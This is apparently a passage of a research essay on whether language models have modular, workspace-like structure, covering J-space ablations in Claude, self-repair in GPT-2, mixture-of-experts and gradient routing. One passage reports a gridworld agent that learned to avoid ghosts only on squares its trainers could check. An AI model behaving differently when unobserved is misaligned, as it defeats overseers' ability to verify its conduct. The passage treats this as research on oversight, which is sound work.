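Accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero when the ablation covered the widest range of layers. In a set of 14 tasks, the model did about as well as before at judging the sentiment of a text, recognising ungrammatical sentences, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions. It fell well below the smaller Haiku model at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Performance on mathematical problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate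 results were then in the text.

Removing the J-space harms flexible reasoning and spares much routine processing, but this is only half of a double dissociation. The researchers didn't also remove a routine process and show that flexible reasoning survived, so the tasks that failed might just be more fragile. Random ablations of the same kind help rule out general damage, but not this difference in fragility.

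It is also hard to predict which tasks will need the J-space, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Performance on multiple-choice questions about facts held up after the ablation, but performance on trivia questions without options did not. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that one could define a process as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic processes bypass the J-space would be true by definition.

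A further experiment found different roles for different layers. The model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and was then told to name either that country or a different one. According to Dehaene and Naccache, ablating "France" in the early part of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different one. Ablating it in the later part made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. The early representation therefore seems to matter for suppressing an obvious answer, and the later one for producing it.

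### Whether the routine processes are encapsulated

The Spanish experiment is roughly a fixed-input test. The researchers keep the passage the same and change a fact stored elsewhere in the network, and the continuation doesn't change. The process that continues the text therefore appears to be insulated from what the model would report about the passage's language.

But the experiment shows only that this process didn't need one piece of outside information, not that it couldn't use it. The routine circuits may separately represent that the text is Spanish. If so, they might still have access to the J-space but give it little weight when the passage is so clearly Spanish. The argument from the Müller-Lyer illusion has the same weakness. The J-space is also only a small part of what lies outside any given circuit, and the experiment didn't alter the rest of the residual stream.

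Other results suggest that routine processes sometimes use the J-space. When the researchers removed it while the model read ordinary documents, most next-word predictions changed little, but some became noticeably more generic. These depended on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist after whom a species was named. This wouldn't happen if next-word prediction as a whole were encapsulated from the J-space.

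The network's weights also suggest that many circuits can read the J-space. In the middle layers, the next processing step amplifies J-space directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. Anthropic reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones. Some attention steps also seem to specialise in carrying J-space content from one position to another. Disabling the most specialised 1% cut the rate at which the model could report a concept planted in its activations from 54% to 9%. It changed the model's next-word prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for disabling random attention steps. These findings don't show that the circuits for continuing a Spanish passage can read the J-space, since a connection may carry information that a circuit then ignores.

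A better test would use passages whose language is unclear, such as the many short phrases spelled the same in Spanish and Portuguese. Researchers could give the model one of these phrases, swap "Spanish" for "Portuguese" in the J-space at every position, and measure the probability of each language in the continuation. If Portuguese became more likely, the routine process would be using the J-space when the text did not settle the language. If the probabilities stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence of insulation than a plainly Spanish passage can provide.

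A transformer's wiring insulates the first third of its layers from the J-space. Information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so these early layers don't receive the broadcast, and they can't receive what the middle layers have worked out until the model writes a token and reads it back. In the brain, by contrast, the workspace is supposed to send information back to the processors that supply it. The transformer's later layers do receive the broadcast, and nothing in the wiring keeps it from influencing them.

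Gurnee and colleagues write that a language model has "no obviously separable input processors", and that they haven't shown that the processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules. Dehaene and Naccache go further, saying that the model starts without any separation between encapsulated modules and a workspace, but that "such a distinction appears with training". The experiments support a distinction between the J-space and the rest of the processing, but they don't show that the rest is divided into modules.

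### Whether the model can inspect its routine processing

The line-breaking experiment is a weaker example of limited central access than it first seems. The model uses a count of characters that doesn't appear among the things it is poised to report unless someone asks for the count. The same is true of grammar. When the model only had to predict the next word of a passage, the lens didn't show "adjective", even if the passage required one. When the researchers asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared while the model was reading the passage.

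Limited central access in Fodor's sense can't be lifted on request. Dehaene and Naccache see the language model's access on demand as a close parallel to human conscious access. Such access is more like deciding to pay attention to your breathing than trying to inspect your own vision.

The number 46 does not show that the model can inspect its routine processes, for two reasons. First, 46 is a result, and limited central access hides only the steps that lead to a result. Second, the number may not come from the line-breaking process. The model might count again when it reads the question, using different circuits, as the network that learned addition twice did.

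Evidence about how language models calculate is closer to Fodor's view. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work by the same group at Anthropic, which found that when a language model explains how it added two numbers, its explanation has little to do with the method it used. The J-space reveals some intermediate results, but not how the model got from one to the next. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 represented 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. So language models may have something like limited central access to their methods of calculation, and much freer access to the results.

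### The objection about reportability

Gurnee and colleagues accept that the model should be able to report the representations the lens finds, since the lens selects them by their effect on what the model says. Butlin and colleagues extend the point to broadcast, because a method that looks for directions with large effects on later words will tend to find directions that influence much of the network, even if each does so in its own way. They think the evidence is strong that language models have a set of widely accessible representations, but they aren't yet convinced that these representations share the machinery that would make them a single workspace.

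The best reply is that the researchers also found representations without the lens and tested which part of them mattered. For two-step questions, they averaged the model's activations over several prompts that implied the same unspoken concept, such as China. They then split the average into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping only one concept's J-space part for another's changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space. The definition of the lens does not guarantee that silent reasoning will depend so heavily on such a small part of the representation.

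The Spanish experiment also suggests that J-space directions do more than push the model towards certain words. A continuation is made of words, as an answer is, so if that were all the directions did, one might have expected swapping "Spanish" for "French" to disturb the continuation.

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, considers another possibility in his commentary. There may be no intermediate step, and the directions for "France" and "Paris" may be so similar that exchanging one partly exchanges the other. He thinks this is unlikely because exchanging the intermediate concept takes effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answer. He reports that his group reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, although on some prompts exchanging the answer worked about as well as exchanging the intermediate concept.

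A more general objection comes from Johannes Kleiner and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who argued in 2021 that researchers usually infer what people are experiencing from what they report. If a theory bases its predictions on whatever produces those reports, the predictions will always match the inferences, and no experiment could show that the theory is wrong. This objection applies to the J-space if something's presence there is supposed to *prove* that the model is conscious of it, because the lens selects the J-space's contents by their influence on reports.

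The objection doesn't apply to the claim that the J-space works like a workspace, because its predictions about reasoning and routine tasks could have been wrong. Dehaene and Naccache would also reject the assumption that experience is something extra that reports might miss. They expect the "hard problem" of consciousness to disappear once scientists understand in enough detail how the brain processes conscious information. That is a philosophical position, and the experiments on Claude don't support it over its rivals.

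### What this means for claims about consciousness

How much the findings bear on consciousness depends partly on what counts as a module in the theory. If modules must be encapsulated processors, then nobody has shown that a language model has the architecture the theory describes. This requirement also puts the theory at risk. If human vision turned out not to be encapsulated, people wouldn't have that architecture either, and no one would conclude that they aren't conscious.

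Language models come closer if the processors only have to be functionally modular, but the J-space experiments show only that some tasks can proceed without the J-space. They don't show that those tasks depend on separable parts of the network. Butlin and colleagues suggest that a language model may consist of many circuits of very different complexity, more or less mixed together. If so, it is unclear what would make a broadcast *global*. In the original theory, every computation takes place inside some module, and every module receives the broadcast. Without modules, we can say only that many circuits can read the J-space and that some may not be able to.

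One could also drop the requirement for modules and ask only whether some information is widely available for reasoning, speech and control. There is good evidence that it is, and this is evidence for at least a degree of access consciousness in Block's sense. Dehaene and Naccache think this is most of what there is to explain, although they still see important differences between Claude and people, including Claude's lack of a body and of lasting memories of its own past.

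The findings are much less decisive for anyone who thinks phenomenal consciousness is something more. Butlin and colleagues say the study should modestly raise our estimate of the chance that language models have experiences, but they remain very uncertain. Consciousness may require living cells, or particular processors that language models lack, such as those that monitor the state of a body. Theories like this one were designed to explain why people are conscious of some things and not others, so they may leave out conditions that every human brain meets.

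The models' descriptions of themselves don't settle the matter. When Gurnee and colleagues removed part of the J-space while Claude described its own stream of consciousness, its descriptions stayed fluent but became flat and mechanical. The same thing happened when Claude described how an imaginary person felt on opening a letter from someone she hadn't heard from in years, so the change doesn't show that Claude's descriptions of itself had depended on something like an inner life.

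## What interpretability gains and loses with the weaker definition

Interpretability researchers look for modules mainly because they want to understand a network one part at a time, and some define modularity that way. According to *NeurCAM* (2024), Murdoch and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a model is modular if a user can interpret a meaningful portion of it independently of the rest. Functional modularity doesn't guarantee this, because separable parts can still exchange information. How much that matters depends on what a researcher wants to conclude about a part.

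| Conclusion | Does functional modularity support it? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The network needs this part for this ability | Yes | Nothing, if the ablation was fair |
| You can alter this ability and spare that one | Yes, for the abilities tested | Tests of any other ability you want to protect |
| The part works the same when studied alone | No | Encapsulation, or a measure of how other parts affect it |
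| The part cannot be using certain information | No | Wiring that keeps the information out |
| The explanation will hold on unfamiliar inputs | No | Knowledge of what the part can access and how it works, or tests on such inputs |

### Removing and altering abilities

Ablation directly tests whether a network needs a part. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier with four groups of units. The network failed to recognise deer when they switched off one particular group, and succeeded when they switched off the other three instead. That group was therefore both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, regardless of where it got its information.

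If the network can still recognise deer after an ablation, that doesn't show the ablated part played no role, because another part might have made up for the loss. A successful ablation also doesn't show that an ability has gone for good. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on children's stories, then used an existing method to make it forget the 20% that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. Retraining it on 64 of those stories undid most of the forgetting.

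You can also alter one ability and spare another without knowing whether the part of the network behind either one is encapsulated. When Saha and colleagues ablated the motion subspace of their small recurrent networks, colour judgements barely got worse. If you only wanted to disable motion judgements, it wouldn't matter whether colour had influenced them. But there was only one other ability to check in that experiment, and a large language model has far more than anyone could test.

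### Studying a part on its own

A functional module need not meet Fodor's condition for successful science, which is that a subsystem behaves much the same in isolation as it does within the whole system. The group that could recognise deer when isolated might still use information from the other groups when they are running.

Language models provide good evidence that parts behave differently depending on what the rest of the network is doing. When researchers remove a part, later parts often make up for some of the loss, which is called *self-repair*. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed this in *The Hydra Effect* when they ablated whole attention layers. They were surprised to find it even in models trained without *dropout*, a technique that switches off random units during training and so trains a network to work with parts missing.

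The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each attention step in a transformer has several *heads*, which move information between tokens in different ways. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", and three heads do much of the copying of that name to the output.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three heads. The model had scored "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John", and this margin fell only to 2.29. Eight backup heads made up for much of the loss, as their direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backup heads at their original outputs, so they couldn't compensate, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

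Ablating the three main heads would therefore make them look unimportant. The backups would also look unimportant in a study of the intact model, because most of what they can do appears only when the main heads are missing.

Self-repair isn't confined to sentences about Mary and John. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They compared the change in the model's score for the correct next word with the change in the head's *direct effect*, which is how much its own output adds to that score:

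self-repair = change in the word's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later processing has made up for 60% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head. They doubted that such a noisy process had a single explanation.

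*Copy Suppression* (2023) identifies part of the self-repair mechanism in GPT-2 small. Two heads normally suppress names that the model is about to produce. When the three main heads are removed, these two have less to suppress, so they hold the right answer back less. They account for 39% of the self-repair in that task, though they still work the same way.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two units carried just over half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers varied the strength of this signal, λ. At λ = 1 the units have their normal activations, at λ = −1 they have those of a matching statement with the opposite answer, and λ = 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much various later units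 and directions contributed to the right answer. Within this range, the contribution E roughly followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ

"Own" is the contribution when the signal is absent, and γ is the strength of the coupling. An invented unit with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 normally, 1 when the signal is absent and 4 when it is reversed. If you only saw the unit before and after an ablation, you might think it had started compensating for the damage, but it follows the same rule throughout.

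Of the 81 units and directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The researchers chose all 81 because they promote or suppress words about truth or falsehood, so the proportions may not be typical. The fitted lines also predicted contributions at strengths the researchers hadn't used to fit them (R² from 0.65 to 0.91).

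The λ scale also shows why a standard ablation can mislead. Suppose a unit's activation is 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. Setting it to 3, the midpoint, removes the signal. A standard ablation sets it to zero, which is equivalent to λ = −3 and three times as far from the midpoint as the false statement's activation. Much of the apparent repair could then be a response to an exaggerated signal for the wrong answer.

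If Ahmad and colleagues are right, you still can't study such a unit alone, but you may be able to study it together with its main source of input and predict how it will respond to changes in that source. That would be a considerable improvement on unexplained noise. So far they have tested the idea on one true-or-false task and on the GPT-2 example, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule. Their idea may not explain the variation that Rushing and Nanda found in ordinary text.

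It can also be hard to know which parts to study together. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part if you measure only the part's activation, the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of ablating the part in the intact model. Similarly, you can't tell whether an emergency generator is connected by measuring its current while the mains is working. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much the effect of ablating a head grows once the main heads are removed. This measure ranked a backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

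On other tasks, the same measure correlated only weakly with how much repair each head did (average rank correlation 0.12). The weights may supply some of the missing information. Ahmad and colleagues found that units whose input weights aligned closely with what the signal-carrying units wrote tended to have stronger couplings. A researcher could look for such alignments before ablating anything, but the alignments don't show whether a coupling is positive or negative.

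### Ruling out the use of information

Suppose a bank wants to be sure that the part of a network that estimates loan risk doesn't use the applicant's postcode. It isn't enough to show that this part specialises in estimating risk, or that the network can still estimate risk without the part that handles addresses. A specialised part can use any information that reaches it, and in a transformer a great deal of information reaches it.

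Each part reads the residual stream through its own weights. If an earlier part writes the postcode along some direction, a later part whose weights are at right angles to that direction doesn't read it. But a part between them might read the postcode and write something based on it along a direction that the later part does read.

Normalisation can also make a part of the network respond to numbers that its weights ignore. Before a step in a transformer reads the residual stream, it usually rescales the whole vector to a standard size. Suppose the vector is (3, 4) and a part reads only the first number. The vector's length is 5, so the part reads 3/5 = 0.6 after rescaling. If you change the second number to 0, the vector becomes (3, 0), its length is 3, and the part reads 3/3 = 1.

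Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of the self-repair they observed, because removing a head tends to shrink the vector, and rescaling then amplifies everything else. Ahmad and colleagues attribute to it at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, perhaps because they swapped activations instead of deleting them. Either way, strict encapsulation is very hard to achieve in an ordinary transformer, though an effect on overall scale can't convey much detail.

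A fixed-input test can show that changing the postcode has no measurable effect on the risk estimates for particular applications. The part might still use the postcode when the applicant's income is missing. The network might also get the neighbourhood from the name of a school, so changing the postcode would not remove that information.

Backups of this kind occur in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each set separately. Testing sources of information one at a time can therefore miss their combined importance. Researchers can test some combinations, but their number grows too quickly to test them all.

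Causal tests can support the claim that part of a network doesn't use some information in the situations tested, but the claim that it can't use that information requires a fact about the network's architecture, such as the order of the layers.

### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation of a part may be accurate for every input a researcher has tried and still fail on the next one, because the part also uses information that made no difference to the earlier results. In the invented dog-and-wolf classifier, for example, location mattered only for the unclear photographs.

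Cloud and colleagues produced a more worrying example in a simple game. A program moved around a five-by-five grid with a diamond it was supposed to reach and a ghost it was supposed to avoid. The trainers could check which square it had reached in only some rounds, and the program could see which squares they could check. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid ghosts the trainers could check and to go to nearby ghosts they couldn't.

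A researcher who studied only the checked squares would have concluded that the program avoids ghosts. If the part that chose the route had had no access to information about checking, it couldn't have learned this trick. The same applies to any explanation that relies on the unstated assumption that the rest of the network will stay as it was during testing.

Encapsulation wouldn't guarantee that a module behaves the same way outside its usual range. An encapsulated adder that learned only from two-digit numbers may still fail on three-digit ones. In the experiments on true and false statements, the response stopped following a straight line and levelled off when the researchers pushed the signal much beyond its natural range.

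Knowing what procedure a part carries out also helps to predict how it will handle new inputs. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis to neural networks. They distinguish the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure, and argue that no level is sufficient alone. In their example, a study might find the units that represent whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. A claim about the procedure would be that the network first finds the subject, then determines its number and then chooses a matching verb. Unlike the location of the units, this claim gives some idea of what to expect when another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

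### Mixture-of-experts layers

Training doesn't normally produce encapsulated parts, so engineers might try to build them in. A common design that looks suitable is the *mixture-of-experts* layer, which replaces one large processing block with several separate ones, called experts, and a router that decides how much each contributes:

output = g₁(x)E₁(x) + g₂(x)E₂(x) + …

Here x is the token's vector, E₁(x) is the first expert's output, and g₁(x) is the weight the router gives that output. In large models, the router sets most of these weights to zero for any given token, so a model can have many more experts than it uses at once. Engineers use such layers largely to save computation, so this separation need not reduce performance.

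The experts in one layer have separate weights, and none uses another's output to compute its own. But their shared input includes whatever earlier layers have added to the residual stream, and later layers can use what the experts add to it. Also, when a router learns how to divide up the tokens, each expert won't necessarily have a function that a person would recognise.

Gururangan and colleagues' 2021 design, DEMix, instead assigned each expert to one kind of text. They could then disable an expert to approximate a model that had never trained on that kind. Cloud and colleagues tested this on the children's stories, with one expert per layer for forest stories and one for the rest. When they had labelled every forest story, disabling the forest experts made the model worse at such stories, as intended. When some labels were missing, disabling those experts made the model better at forest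 stories. The other experts had learned from the unlabelled forest stories as well as from the much larger set of ordinary ones.

The experts were equally separate in both cases, but the separation helped researchers remove an ability only when they already knew exactly which examples taught it.

### Penalising links between groups

Another approach rewards a network during training for having few or weak links between groups of units. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, pointed out that ordinary training doesn't favour keeping cooperating units close together, because swapping two units along with all their links doesn't change the network's performance. They gave the units positions in space and penalised long links, which produced recognisable modules on many simple tasks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this method to networks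 that learn by trial and error.

Golechha and colleagues reward separation directly. They divide a layer's inputs and outputs into groups and calculate

C = sum of squared weights within groups / sum of all squared weights

and then train the network to minimise its ordinary error minus λC, where λ is now a constant that sets the strength of the reward. If the squared weights within groups add up to 9 and those between groups add up to 1, then C is 0.9. An ordinary image classifier scored only about 0.6 when the researchers divided it into two groups as cleanly as their method could. A random division would score 0.5.

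In their modular image classifier, the groups specialised in different classes. The researchers found the *effective circuit* for each class by repeatedly deleting weights that didn't affect the answer. The circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61% more weights than those in the modular one. Smaller circuits should be quicker to examine, but they aren't necessarily easier to understand.

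They also trained GPT-2 small in this way. About 30% of the correct predictions they examined depended on all four groups in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the modular model. This difference probably overstates the method's benefit a little, because nobody had trained the ordinary model to fit those four groups. The result still suggests that a researcher could explain most of the modular model's predictions without looking at every group.

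The reported losses in performance are small. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) had already reported little loss of accuracy from a similar kind of training in small networks. Golechha and colleagues found no loss of overall performance on the tasks they tried, and a one-layer transformer learned a form of clock arithmetic perfectly even with completely separate groups. In GPT-2 small, however, they could separate each layer only up to a point without harming performance, and that point varied between layers. They left the trade-off for harder tasks and larger models to future work. There is some reason to expect a trade-off there, since they also show mathematically that separate groups can represent far fewer nearly independent directions than one large group. They present this as an advantage because it leaves researchers less to search, but it also means that the network can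 represent less.

A score close to 1 doesn't guarantee that little information crosses between groups. A link with a weight of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the sum of squares, so many weak links can remain without lowering the score much. In GPT-2 small, the researchers separated only the second processing step in each layer, so the attention steps could still mix information from all the groups. Complete separation throughout a network would be much closer to encapsulation, but so far they have achieved it only in a tiny model.

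### Gradient routing

The method in Cloud and colleagues' title, *gradient routing*, restricts which parts of a network learn from which examples. Training works backwards through the network to find out how each unit contributed to the error. Gradient routing multiplies this learning signal by a number, α, on each link:

signal at unit v = Σ α × (signal at unit u) × (effect of v on u)

The sum runs over the units u that v feeds into. In ordinary training, α is always 1. If the trainers set it to zero on every link leading back to a region, the region learns nothing from that example. They can choose different values for each example, so one region can learn mainly about forests while another doesn't. The forward calculation stays the same, so every region can still use the others' outputs during and after training.

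For example, one network compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Its trainers used digits 0 to 4 to train the part that produces the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 to train the part that produces the last 16. They also penalized large values. A separate network, given only the last 16 numbers, could reconstruct digits 5 to 9 but produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. This is direct evidence, which an ablation alone wouldn't have provided, that the last 16 numbers contain little information about digits 0 to 4.

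In a language model, the researchers routed the word "California" to a single position in the residual stream. They could then steer the model towards writing about California by adding one number there. Words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" also became associated with that position, although they had not been routed.

Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. They suggest that once a region has learned something useful from the routed examples, it also helps with related examples that nobody has routed. The network then makes fewer errors on those, so training pushes other regions less to learn the same thing. On this account, absorption works because the region isn't encapsulated. The DEMix experts didn't show it, since only one expert per layer was active at a time.

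Absorption makes gradient routing useful when labels are incomplete. For the children's stories, the researchers added units to the model, routed selected words from the labelled forest stories to them and deleted the units after training. When some forest stories had no labels, this was more effective at removing the model's ability to predict forest stories than retraining it without the labelled ones. When all the forest stories were labelled, leaving them out of training was the most robust method. Gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, especially when more text was routed.

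A test on a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, shows that the first ablation can be very unselective. The researchers routed 20 words related to viruses to one region and then deleted it. The model's error rose by 1.69 on texts about dangerous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages, so the region clearly contributed to more than biology. After the researchers retrained the model briefly on ordinary text and then on two biology examples, its error remained 0.18 above the original level for biology and 0.03 above it for web pages. They therefore removed one ability and largely spared the rest, but they needed extra training to repair the damage to the other abilities.

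In the game with the diamond and the ghost, the researchers combined gradient routing with two experts. When the program reached a square they could check, only the expert for that kind of square learned. After training, they used the diamond expert alone. When they could check 5% of squares, it performed about as well as programs trained by other methods with six times as much checking. Both experts received the whole state of the game, including which squares the trainers could check, so the diamond expert could have behaved differently when nobody was checking. In practice, it still headed for diamonds.

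### Measuring encapsulation or settling for specialisation

Strict encapsulation is a poor test for transformers, because nearly every part would fail it and we would learn little about any of them. Researchers could instead measure how encapsulated each part is. In the dog-and-wolf classifier, suppose replacing a dog photograph with a wolf photograph raises the probability of "wolf" by 0.80, while changing the belief about location raises it by 0.04. The outside information then has one-twentieth as much influence as the input. If changing the belief raised the probability by 0.40 instead, studying the part by itself would miss much of what determines its answers.

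The slope γ from the true-or-false experiments already measures insulation from one source of information. Seven of the 81 units and directions had slopes near zero, so on that task they were almost insulated from the main signal. A researcher would have much better grounds for studying one of these seven on its own than for studying one with a steep slope.

The main argument against this programme is the amount of testing it requires. A network with 100 parts has 9,900 ordered pairs of parts, and each pair may need testing on many inputs. Testing combinations of parts would add more. Much practical work seems not to need the programme. Researchers have removed abilities and steered models after checking only that the intended behaviour changed and other behaviour mostly didn't. Absorption suggests that more encapsulation could make some of this work harder. Stokes and Bergeron's proposal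 to look for functionally independent systems, without requiring encapsulation, also counts against the programme.

Specialisation seems to be enough for removing or steering an ability, as long as someone tests the result as well as the part. It isn't enough for the bank, which needs to know what its risk estimate depends on. But the bank only needs to know how far one part responds to one kind of information, including school names and other clues the network could use to infer the postcode, so it doesn't have to measure all 9,900 pairs.
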